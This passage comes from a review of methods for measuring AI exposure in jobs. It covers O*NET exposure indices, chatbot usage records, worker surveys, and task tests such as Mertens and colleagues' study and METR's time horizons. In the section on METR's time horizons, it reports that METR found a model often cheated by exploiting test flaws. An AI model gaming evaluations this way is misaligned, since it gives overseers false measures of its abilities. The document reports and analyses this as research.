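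Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give unbuilt software, because the answer depends on the purpose of the index. The purpose does matter, since someone planning next year's retraining courses might reasonably give such software little credit, while someone planning for 2036 might give it a lot. But data can help too, because researchers can check later whether the software appeared. The 2023 examples of E2 included summarising documents longer than 2,000 words and finding recent facts online, both of which an ordinary chatbot can now do. A study of how quickly other E2 tasks became E1 would give forecasters some basis for choosing δ.

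The new ratings also change who counts as exposed. In the version with both context and calibration, court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. The share of workers in occupations above 0.5 falls from 4.7% to 0.5% in the lowest-paid fifth and rises from 34.2% to 38.4% in the highest-paid fifth. A programme that offered help to workers in occupations above 0.5 would therefore shift towards higher-paid workers. Calibration contributes to this shift because Claude's users do a lot of well-paid office work, so Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do.

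The new ratings pass some simple checks. When one physical and one non-physical task are picked at random, the four new versions rate the non-physical task as more exposed 87% to 92% of the time, compared with about 82% for the 2023 index, counting ties as half. But it is easy to recognise that a chatbot can't do physical work, and nobody with experience in the occupations checked the labels. The models that produced the ratings are also much smaller than the leading systems whose abilities they had to judge, which may have made the ratings too cautious.

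### The official US categories and the O*NET review

The Bureau of Labor Statistics used Felten's scores, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, to find occupations that needed a closer look in its employment projections. In August 2026 it published its own classification, which rates each occupation's exposure as low, moderate, high or very high. According to TechInformed, the classification combines three indices of what AI could do with two measures of how people use Claude and Microsoft Copilot.

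The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) puts an occupation in the "very high" group because its exposure is higher than that of other occupations. If AI improved equally at everyone's work, no occupation would change group. The three indices of potential exposure behind the categories also describe AI no later than mid-2023. The categories are therefore better for comparing bookkeepers with nurses than for estimating how much of a bookkeeper's work AI can do now.

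TechInformed reports that 206 occupations are in the top group. They include customer service representatives and web developers. The Bureau expects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5% by 2035 and employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4%. Its forecasters evidently consider much more than exposure, including the demand for each occupation's work.

Putka and colleagues went further in June 2026 and proposed 16 new indices for O*NET itself. None of them is in O*NET yet. The proposal has four groups:

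| What the indices would rate | Number | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | 4 | Does AI have the level of knowledge this occupation needs? |
| Task performance | 4 | Could AI automate this task, or help a person do it? |
| Contextual performance | 4 | Could AI do or support work such as mentoring a new colleague? |
| Overall job performance | 4 | Could AI do the whole job described in this advertisement? |

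The indices come in pairs, one for automation and one for helping a person, except for those on knowledge and skills. Contextual performance is psychologists' term for behaviour that keeps an organisation running but is not part of anyone's formal tasks. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect contextual performance less than it affects listed tasks. They think earlier indices may have overstated AI's effect on jobs by leaving out contextual performance.

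Several of the proposed indices would rate an occupation as a whole instead of adding up its tasks. This could account for tasks that depend on one another, and rating individual job advertisements could show differences between employers. But O*NET has no lists of contextual behaviour, so language models would have to write them. The models would probably produce common examples, such as welcoming new staff, and miss less common ones, such as a bookkeeper phoning the foreman before she chases a customer for money.

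Language models would also do the rating, partly to save money and partly because they may have some information about both the job and AI. Putka and colleagues point out that people who know a job well often don't know what AI can do, while AI experts often don't understand the job. Averaging their answers reduces random errors but not the errors that a whole group shares. Language models could also share errors, for example if they were trained on similar descriptions of bookkeeping. Comparing a sample of their ratings with attempts to do the work using AI would therefore be a better check than comparing the models with one another.

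### What a rating of one sentence hides

All the ratings give a task one label, even though the work varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose the bookkeeper reconciles 100 payments. Ninety-five are ordinary and take two minutes each, 190 minutes in total. The other five are like the payment with the deduction for the cracked floor and take 40 minutes each, 200 minutes in total. If AI did all the ordinary ones instantly and none of the others, it would handle 95% of payments but save only 49% of her time, so the task would be rated E0. If the unusual payments took 30 minutes each, AI would save 56% of her time and the task would be rated E1. A rater who sees only "Reconcile records of bank transactions" cannot tell which case applies.

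The label also gives little information about how much time AI saves. A task gets the same label whether AI saves 51% or 99% of the time, but a different one if AI saves 49%. An occupation in which every task is E1 might therefore need anywhere from about half as many hours of work as before to almost none.

The "equal quality" condition implicitly requires reliability. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and 20 minutes with AI, including a quick check, but one result in ten contains an error that the check misses and that takes five hours to fix. The average time with AI is then 50 minutes (20 plus a tenth of 300), and the task fails the test. With one such error in 100, the average is 23 minutes and the task passes. In both studies the raters had to guess the error rate, because they judged descriptions of tasks, not work that an AI system had done.

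People also use AI for some tasks that get low ratings. Mouchel and colleagues' calibrated version gave E0 to 304 of the 1,288 tasks in its calibration data for which people were already using Claude. Most of these 304 tasks involved some drafting or record-keeping but were mainly other work. If AI saves a nurse 20 minutes of note-writing on a two-hour task, the task still counts as unexposed.

Finally, a score that adds up separate labels treats the tasks as independent. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that if jobs can't really be divided into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". The Bureau of Labor Statistics says all five of its sources ignore bottlenecks and other connections between parts of a job. A label for bank reconciliation doesn't show that the year-end close has to wait for the reconciliation, or that the bookkeeper learns about disputed payments while doing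 it.

### The case for exposure indices as early signals

Researchers who build these indices mostly don't present them as forecasts of job loss. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when employers would adopt language models. Mouchel and colleagues describe exposure as a forward-looking signal of where AI might plausibly apply. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* treats the scores as valuable approximations for research but urges caution in using them for policy.

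This defence is reasonable because records of use can't show what AI could do for people who haven't tried it, and testing AI on thousands of tasks is expensive. Ratings can cover every occupation in the database before employers adopt AI, and researchers can repeat them cheaply as AI improves. A labour ministry with money for ten detailed studies could use an index to choose which occupations to study first.

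The indices also appear more reliable for ranking occupations than for counting exposed workers. At half credit, the 2023 index and Mouchel and colleagues' calibrated version rank occupations in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean identical order), even though their counts of exposed workers differ by six million. The correlation falls to 0.54 when only E1 (what AI can do without additional software) is counted.

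However, agreement between indices is weaker evidence than it seems. Yu (2026) points out in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* that the scores by Felten and by Eloundou and colleagues aren't independent, because both use O*NET. The 2023 index and Mouchel and colleagues' update aren't independent either. They rate largely the same task statements, so they miss the same unlisted work.

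## Records and surveys of AI use at work

Raters have to imagine what AI could do with a task, but the companies that run chatbots can look at what people already ask for. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have each sorted large samples of conversations into O*NET's categories. Other researchers have asked workers directly. The two methods produce conflicting findings about which tasks people use AI for. Both leave out most rare work, for reasons that have little to do with whether AI could do it.

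### Matching conversations to tasks

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method. The researchers took a million conversations from free and individual paid accounts and used Claude to match each one to the most relevant O*NET task. They arranged the task statements in a tree so that Claude could choose a broad group, then a narrower one, then a single statement. To protect privacy, they reported a task only if it had at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

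Usage records usually include what someone typed but not their occupation. Handa and colleagues point out that a question about nutrition could come from a dietitian or from someone on a diet, and either would count towards a dietitian's tasks. Much of the use isn't for work. In February 2026, Anthropic classified 42% of conversations on its Claude.ai service as personal and 12% as coursework.

*Working with AI* describes how Microsoft's researchers sorted 200,000 US conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from the first nine months of 2024. Half were a random sample, and in the other half the user had rated an answer. The researchers sorted the conversations by O*NET's 332 intermediate activities instead of by single tasks, because more than 30 occupations have their own programming tasks, and a conversation about code doesn't show which of these occupations the user belongs to.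 A single intermediate activity covers all of those programming tasks. A conversation could match several activities or none.

The researchers labelled each conversation twice, once for the user's goal and once for what the AI did. If the bookkeeper asks how to print a document, her goal is to operate office equipment, but the AI is training her to use it. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities had nothing in common. Any labour Copilot saves may therefore be that of someone other than the user, such as the colleague who used to help with the printer.

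An occupation's "AI applicability score" adds up the following product for each of its activities:

w × c × s.

Here w is the activity's weight in the occupation, c is the share of conversations in which the AI completed the user's task, and s is the share in which it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. An activity with a weight of 10%, a completion rate of 80% and a scope of 50% adds 4 percentage points to the score. Any activity that makes up less than 0.05% of Copilot use adds nothing. The final score is the average of two scores, one calculated from users' goals and the other from the AI's actions.

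Scoring AI use by broad activity, rather than by single task, gives unusual tasks credit for AI use in easier ones. If people often use Copilot to respond to customers' problems, every task within that activity gets credit, including the payment with the deduction for the cracked floor.

### How concentrated use is

A few tasks account for a large part of Claude use. The table combines figures from Anthropic's January 2026 and March 2026 editions. Developers use the API to build Claude into their own software.

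| Data from | Ten most common tasks, share of Claude.ai use | Ten most common tasks, share of API use |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | Not tracked |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

In November 2025, correcting errors in software was the most common task in both columns, with 6% of Claude.ai conversations and 10% of API records. The later fall on Claude.ai came partly from programmers moving to Claude Code, a coding tool whose use Anthropic counts under the API, and partly from a rise in personal questions about topics such as sport and home maintenance, so it doesn't show that people had started giving AI a wider range of work. Claude Code also splits a piece of work into many small requests, which the labelling software may count as different tasks.

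The newest edition (Anthropic, 2026) came out in June. It doesn't update these figures in its main text, but it samples conversations continuously, while earlier editions each used a single week. This matters for work that people do once a year. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from one week in November would have missed that surge and would also miss most bookkeepers' year-end close.

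In data from December 2024 and January 2025, Handa and colleagues found AI use in at least a quarter of the tasks for about 36% of occupations, in at least half for about 11%, and in at least three-quarters for about 4%. Anthropic later raised the 36% figure to 49% by combining several editions of the data. The figure barely changed with the February 2026 data.

The 50% for marketing managers means that half of their task statements had enough conversations, which could be as few as 15 in a million and could come from anyone in any job. It doesn't show that marketing managers used AI for half of their work, or that most of them used it at all. Because the percentages combine editions, a task that appears in one edition still counts even if it is missing from later ones.

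Microsoft's researchers varied their threshold from 0.001% to 1% of use, which greatly changed the share of workers with a given amount of their work covered. They chose 0.05% because it left the fewest occupations with a coverage of exactly zero or one, which makes it useful for ranking occupations. They conclude that usage data alone can't give reliable absolute figures of this kind.

Anthropic has tried to improve on counting tasks with a measure it calls effective AI coverage. It weights each task by its estimated share of working time and by how often Claude succeeds at it, as judged by Claude itself. Claude.ai users bring only two of data entry workers' nine tasks to Claude, or 22%, but one of the two, reading and entering data, takes up most of the job. If that task took 70% of the workers' time and Claude succeeded at it 80% of the time, it alone would give an effective coverage of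 56%. For microbiologists, effective coverage is lower than the share of tasks covered, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the long hours with laboratory equipment.

### Observed exposure and its zeros

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined Anthropic's records with the 2023 exposure ratings to make a measure called observed exposure. They wanted to know which of the tasks that AI could speed up people were already automating at work. Mouchel and colleagues give the formula for a single task:

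r = [1 if U ≥ 100, otherwise 0] × [1 if β ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0] × α.

U is the number of times the task appears in work-related Claude use. β is the task's 2023 rating of 1, 0.5 or 0, where 0.5 means the task needs additional software. α ranges from 0.5, when people work through the task with Claude, to 1, when they hand it over completely. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by Claude's estimates of how long workers spend on each task.

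The example below uses invented numbers for a bookkeeper's year-end close. In it, α is a weighted average that counts automated use as 1 and all other use as 0.5.

| Work-related uses (U) | 2023 rating (β) | Share of use that is automated | Score (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.7 |
| 150 | 0.5 | None | 0.5 |
| 99 | 0.5 | All | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0 | All | 0 |

The first step gives the close a score of zero if it appears 99 times, even if Claude did it perfectly every time. The close could easily appear that rarely, because Massenkoff and McCrory used Anthropic's datasets from August and November 2025, and a firm whose financial year ends in December closes its books in the new year. The second step gives it zero if GPT-4 judged in 2023 that AI couldn't speed it up, no matter how many people have since shown that it can. The third step can halve the score but not reduce it to zero.

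The threshold of 100 observations is about 0.0025% of the traffic, so the total is roughly four million. An equal split among O*NET's 18,796 occupation-task pairs would give each about 213. A task with less than about half of an equal share therefore scores zero, and most tasks outside the most common ones must have less than an equal share, because the most common take far more.

These steps help explain why only 7.6% of tasks, about 1,300, counted as used in the data to which Mouchel and colleagues calibrated their ratings. Anthropic had found more than 3,000 different tasks in a single week of Claude.ai conversations. More than half of the tasks people brought to Claude therefore count as unexposed, many presumably because too few of the conversations involving them were about work.

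A zero can also mean that people do the task with a different product. Mouchel and colleagues mention lawyers who rely on specialised legal services, which don't appear in Anthropic's records. Other tasks have legal or practical barriers. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies. This task is fully exposed according to the 2023 ratings, and Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed it up, but they had never seen Claude do it.

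The filter for earlier ratings prevents the measure from detecting rare tasks that AI has become able to do since 2023, which a new measure should detect. The filter is still a reasonable guard against false matches. If the software wrongly matches a gardener's question to the physical task of pruning trees, the filter stops that match from counting as evidence that AI prunes trees. It also removes little use overall, because tasks with a rating of zero make up only 3% of Claude use.

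Observed exposure can also be too high. Once a task passes both tests, it gets the same score whether 1% of the people who do it use Claude or all of them do. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%, but this doesn't mean that Claude does three-quarters of their work. About 30% of US workers are in occupations with a score of zero, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders. For computer and mathematical occupations as a group, observed exposure is 33%, while theoretical exposure is 94% based on the 2023 ratings. The gap combines work that AI can't do, work that people haven't tried giving it, and work that Anthropic couldn't see.

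### Asking workers

A survey can include people who never use AI and can cover every AI product. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin, David Deming and Tyler Schumacher ran the survey that Equitable Growth published. In each of four rounds, they recruited about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 from an online panel and weighted the answers to match the US population.

Participants typed in their job title and chose the closest occupation from a list of suggestions. The survey then showed them ten O*NET activities, and they picked the ones they did regularly, 4.7 on average. Those who used generative AI at work then chose the activities it regularly helped them with. The researchers regard their figures as a lower bound because people may not notice AI built into other software, such as automatic writing suggestions.

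By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024, according to Equitable Growth's summary. The researchers call this adoption "widespread but shallow", a contrast that is clearest when comparing occupations with tasks.

| Share of workers using AI | Share of occupations that exceed it | Share of tasks that exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | More than 80% | More than 40% |
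| 50% | 40% | Less than 3% |
| 70% | 16% | None |

The occupation figures count anyone who uses AI at work, while the task figures count only people who use it for that task. Computer and information research scientists had the highest rate among occupations (87%) and animal caretakers the lowest (5%). The tasks with the highest rates were reading documents to gather technical information (61%), preparing research reports (61%), and designing integrated computer systems (60%).

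An occupation can have a high rate of AI use even if none of its tasks does, because people use AI for different parts of the same job. If 30% of workers used AI for each of five tasks, and their choices were independent, 83% would use it for at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). The choices aren't independent, since some people use AI for much more of their work than others. The task alone explained only 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it, while the task and the worker together explained 44%.

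Some of these differences may shrink as people gain experience. AI users who had started at least six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users with similar jobs and backgrounds. This may be because early users are keener on AI, but workers whose other tasks commonly involve AI were also more likely to use it for a given task. That is some evidence that people apply what they learn on one task to others.

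Exposure ratings predicted AI use moderately well across occupations but were far off for some. Based on the 2023 ratings, Equitable Growth's researchers would have expected 61% of medical secretaries to use AI, but only 17% did. Privacy rules could explain much of that gap. For construction equipment operators, the prediction was 20%, but 61% reported using AI. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because the researchers included occupations with as few as 20 respondents. With a sample that small, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

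A zero in the survey needs to be read as cautiously as one in the chat records. Nobody reported using AI to record service or repair activities, although the task is largely paperwork. Even if 10% of people who do a task used AI for it, a sample of 20 would have a 12% chance of including no AI users (0.9²⁰).

### Why chat records favour generic activities

The survey results and the chat records differ greatly on what AI does at work. Equitable Growth's researchers compared their survey results with data on ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude (the Claude data is from Anthropic's March 2025 release). They sorted the data from all four sources into O*NET's 332 intermediate activities, so the figures below aren't comparable with the earlier ones for Anthropic's ten most common tasks.

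| | Survey | Claude | ChatGPT | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI use in the largest activity | 4.1% | 16.7% | 15.1% | 23.2% |
| Share in the ten largest | 22.2% | 46.0% | 53.0% | 60.8% |
| Correlation with the survey | – | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The three chat sources also disagree with one another, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.38.

The researchers attribute much of this to how software labels conversations. An O*NET activity usually combines something people do, such as editing, with a reason for doing it. If an economics professor asks AI to analyse data for a research project, the correct label is "Research topics in area of expertise". Software given only the request will probably choose an activity about analysing data, which isn't on the professor's list. Similarly, if a bookkeeper asks AI to make a message about the cracked floor more polite, the software might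 label the request as editing.

Their most persuasive evidence is that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are labeled "Edit written materials or documents", while only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list that task. Those workers would have to use ChatGPT more than six times as much as everyone else to account for this. More likely, other people are editing reports, contracts and essays as part of other tasks.

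Anthropic's newest edition links about 9,700 users' survey answers to samples of their Claude sessions. Managers are 23% of the respondents, but management tasks make up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic infers that managers use Claude for things other than managing. Some may also be using it for management work that the software labels as writing or research, such as preparing for a difficult staff meeting.

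Mislabelling can't explain the whole gap in concentration, because the two methods count different things. The survey's researchers write the number of conversations about a task as

C = ω × a × n,

where ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of people doing it who use AI for it, and n is the number of conversations each occasion takes. If two tasks are equally common and equally likely to involve AI, but one takes ten messages and the other takes one, the first will appear ten times as often in ChatGPT's data, which counts every message. The survey counts each worker and task once, whether the worker uses AI for it every hour or once a week. This makes use look more evenly spread than it is. The survey also can't record generic uses that aren't on a worker's list.

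The true concentration of AI use at work is therefore probably somewhere between the two. The chat records may be the better source on basic activities, such as how much people use AI for writing, which is the most common activity in both ChatGPT's data and earlier rounds of the survey. The survey has an advantage for questions about bookkeepers because it identifies which respondents are bookkeepers.

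### What each method can show about rare tasks

Chat records capture what people did without relying on memory, so in principle they could reveal a task that nobody has listed. Anthropic groups conversations by what users ask for, without using O*NET. For privacy reasons, it reports a group only if it includes at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts, so a request that comes up in only one building firm would not appear.

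The survey misses rare work at an earlier stage, because of what it asks. It asks about regular tasks, which rules out many that people do once a year, and it shows respondents only the ten most important activities. To check whether these shorter lists were representative, the researchers compared how common each activity was in them and in O*NET's full lists. The correlation was 0.88, which supports using the survey to describe the overall mix of listed work. It doesn't show whether people use AI more or less for the activities left out than for those shown.

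The sample is also too small for many occupations. Bookkeeping clerks hold about 0.9% of US jobs, so about 125 of the nearly 14,000 respondents should be bookkeepers. If only bookkeepers did a task, at least 16% of them would have to do it to meet the survey's minimum of 20 people. Wind turbine technicians and solar installers together would provide about four respondents.

Even when a rare task appears in the chat records, its success rate may be misleading, because users choose which tasks to give the AI. In November 2025, Claude succeeded on about 60% of API requests for tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45% for tasks that would take five hours or more. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly as tasks got longer, which Anthropic suggests is because users there can correct Claude along the way. Anthropic also warns that if people avoid tasks they expect Claude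 to fail, these rates overstate what AI can do across all work. For example, the bookkeeper might ask Claude about the disputed payment only after she has phoned the foreman and can explain the deduction.

Anthropic asked its linked respondents what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and across occupations their estimates were consistently higher than the observed exposure in Claude's records. This is consistent with the records missing a lot of feasible work, but the respondents are also unusually heavy users, and 30% of them work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Respondents with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year, and were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people when asked what AI would never be able to do.

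Linking the two kinds of data could help correct the labels. Anthropic knows these respondents' occupations, so it could add to its software's input which users were bookkeepers and count how many conversations moved from "editing" to a bookkeeping task. To learn about rare work, it could also ask respondents what unusual thing they last had to deal with and whether they had tried using AI for it.

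## Tests that draw their tasks from occupational lists

Chat records miss the tasks that people haven't tried giving to AI. Researchers can test those tasks directly by taking them from O*NET, having AI systems do them and judging the results. But a task statement like "Reconcile records of bank transactions" doesn't include any records to reconcile, so someone has to create a specific example before anyone can do the task. Two research teams used language models to create these examples.

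### Turning task statements into test questions

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, started with 18,786 O*NET tasks and had GPT-4 pick out those that a text-only language model could speed up by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote six instances of each selected task, using only the occupation's title and the task statement. An instance could be about 150 words long, had to contain all the information needed to do the task, and had to be answerable in text. GPT-5 also checked the instances and rewrote the ones that failed.

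In one task, a restaurant's payment system is down and a waiter has to write three bills for a table of five, with a happy-hour discount, two tax rates and a gift card. In another, a training specialist has a $150,000 budget and must design a nine-month programme to develop future managers. The first task was estimated to take five minutes and the second a week.

Mertens and colleagues collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, with five models answering each task instance. The raters were US workers recruited online who reported at least six months' experience in an occupation. Each chose a task from a list for that occupation, confirmed that the instance was realistic and representative, and rated the five answers without being told that AI had written them. They also estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers discarded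 and replaced about 43% of the data, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates. By July 2026 they had 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks.

Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9, according to how a hypothetical manager would see it.

| Score | Meaning | Share of answers with at least this score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Needs substantial or complete rework | 100% |
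| 4–6 | Useful after editing | Not reported |
| 7 | Usable without edits, minimally sufficient | 60% |
| 8 | Usable without edits, as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Usable without edits, better than an average worker's | 27% |

Mertens and colleagues count a score of 7 or more as a success. Success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal occupations to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The rate was 63.9% in office and administrative support, which includes bookkeepers, and 55.6% in computing and mathematics. Repair work ranks highest because the test covers only what a repairer could put in writing, not the physical repairs.

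The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, whereas larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

### Success and task length

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. With T as the time a person needs, in minutes, the curve fitted to all 41 models is

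log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀T,

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a one-hour task, log₁₀60 is 1.78, so the log-odds are 0.54 and the chance of success is 63%. For a ten-hour task the log-odds are 0.27 and the chance is 57%. Making a task ten times longer therefore costs about six percentage points.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fits the same kind of curve to software tasks. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. When Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the curve from METR's 2025 data, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as their own. The table applies both slopes to an imaginary system that succeeds at 60%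 of one-hour tasks.

| Time a person needs | Success with a slope of −0.27 | Success with a slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

The best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

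Horizons this long are hard to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and the November update added longer ones. METR (2026) also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June, often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The trend is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

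A horizon also gives little information about reliability. GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on the model for those, but would waste money running it again on the tasks it always failed.

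Doubling times from the two tests aren't comparable either. Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task the best models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This looks faster than METR's trend because their success curve is so flat that a small improvement in success rates greatly increases the task length at a given rate. For the best models, the log-odds of success rose by 0.411 a year, and the slope was −0.308 per tenfold increase in task length. Dividing one by the other gives growth of 1.33 powers of ten a year, or a doubling every 2.7 months. With METR's slope, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling every 9.5 months. The curve for all 41 models crosses 50% at about 100 hours, so this group, which includes GPT-3.5, would have a longer horizon than GPT-6 Astra. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in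 success rates.

They call the steep pattern "crashing waves", because AI would go quickly from failing at a task to doing it well, and the shallow pattern a "rising tide". At the pace in their data, AI's success rate on a task would take nearly 11 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Combining METR's 2025 slope with its latest doubling time gives about four years for a software task. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between those two estimates, but workers would have much less time to adjust at the four-year pace.

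### Why the slopes differ

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why their curve is flatter than METR's. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks changed its slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Fitting a separate curve to each model didn't make their slope much steeper. Errors in the raters' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think a more important reason may be that METR's tasks have definite right answers, while office work often doesn't.

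Differences in the range of task lengths don't seem to explain it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises with task length between two and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. Most tasks in Mertens and colleagues' test take between one and ten hours, a range in which METR's tasks do get harder with length.

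Subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because the slope for computing and mathematical occupations in Mertens and colleagues' own data is −0.29, close to the overall figure. How the researchers set and marked the tasks probably matters more. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes failures on long tasks more to AI agents' difficulty in stringing together many actions than to a lack of skill for any single step. METR's agents have to carry out those actions on a computer, where an early mistake can ruin the result, whereas Mertens and colleagues' models wrote one short answer for each task. The researchers told GPT-5 to invent instances that a good answer could cover in three pages, so a week of designing a management programme became a description of the programme. That description may be little harder to write than an account of an hour's work.

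In one of the paper's examples of a good answer, the task was to create a training session on new office software, including a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The answer has a sensible timetable and tells the trainer to send out links to a guide and a quiz, but it includes neither. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit, if it had any effect, would have hurt performance on long tasks. That would be true if raters expected the finished work, but if they accepted an outline, the limit made long tasks easier.

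Mistakes by raters would also flatten the curve. Each instance had about five answers, and nearly every answer had only one rater. If success really fell from 90% on short tasks to 30% on long ones, but raters misjudged a quarter of all answers, the measured rate would fall from 70% to 40%, half the true decline.

People who need to use the result may also judge it more harshly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI and asked its own researchers to score the designs. They judged none of them useful. This was one difficult kind of research work, so the result isn't comparable to a 60% average for thousands of office tasks, but these judges knew exactly how they would have used a good design. The shallow slope is good evidence about short written answers, but much weaker evidence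 that AI can do a week's work almost as well as an hour's.

### The projection to 2030

If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to succeed at 88–97% of the text-based tasks in their data by 2030, depending on how long the tasks take. The range is 85–96% for answers as good as an average worker's and 78–91% for answers better than that.

A rise of 0.411 a year in the log-odds of success multiplies the odds by about 1.5 each year. On 90-minute tasks, the odds were about 1.5 to 1 in the second quarter of 2024, a 60% success rate. If this trend continued, they would be ten times as high by the start of 2030, at 15 to 1, a 94% success rate. Even then, a system could still be unlikely to complete a bookkeeper's whole task list without a failure.

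The projection assumes that models keep improving at the same pace and that performance on long and short tasks keeps rising together. It also depends on the shape of the curve near 100%, where data are sparse, although a different formula gave similar results. Mertens and colleagues call it an upper bound because developers may be unable to keep increasing computing power as quickly as before. But progress could also speed up, as the doubling time of METR's horizon has fallen from seven months to less than four, and the newest models in Mertens and colleagues' test are from August 2025.

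### What the sampling leaves out

The test covers far more listed tasks than hand-written questions could, but it still leaves out about two-thirds of O*NET.

| Stage | Tasks remaining | Share of O*NET tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All task statements | 18,786 | 100% |
| GPT-4 expects time savings of at least 10% | 11,768 | 63% |
| GPT-5 can write enough valid instances | 11,536 | 61% |
| Workers have rated the answers | 6,648 | 35% |

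The success rates therefore apply to work that a language model had already judged suitable for language models. The last stage isn't a random selection either, because workers chose which task to rate and may have preferred familiar ones. Small occupations may also have few members on a survey platform.

An advantage of these tests over chat records is that they can count a task done once a year as much as one done every hour. Participants in the study by Mertens and colleagues also reported how often the task comes up in their job. But Mertens and colleagues break down their results by duration, job family and model, not by frequency, so the results don't show whether AI does worse on tasks a worker rarely does.

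The hidden tail is harder to reach. GPT-5 worked from only a general task statement and was told to write problems that professionals typically face. Raters then rejected any instance they found unrealistic or unrepresentative, and were shown a replacement. This is a sensible way to remove nonsense the model made up, but it can also remove real but unusual cases. For example, a bookkeeper might well say that the payment with a deduction for a cracked floor could happen but isn't representative of bank reconciliation.

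Losing those cases would barely change the average success rate, but it could leave out a large share of working time. In the earlier example of 100 payments, the five unusual ones took 51% of the bookkeeper's time. If AI succeeded at 70% of ordinary payments and 20% of unusual ones, its success rate would be 67.5% across all payments and 70% with the unusual ones removed. Weighted by working time, the rate across all payments would be 44%. The rejected instances would be worth studying separately, along with the raters' reasons for rejecting them.

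An instance about the cracked floor would also be much easier than the real case. Because every instance had to be self-contained, the text would have to mention that the foreman had agreed to a deduction, and most of the real work was finding that out. Raters saw only the short text and the models' answers, with no real workplace files. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes work that depends on opening and editing files or on repeated conversations with other people. They also dropped data from participants who said they lacked the context to judge the answers, which may have removed some of the tasks where local knowledge matters most. Tests built from professionals' own files, such as OpenAI's GDPval, avoid part of this problem.

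### Exams written by language models

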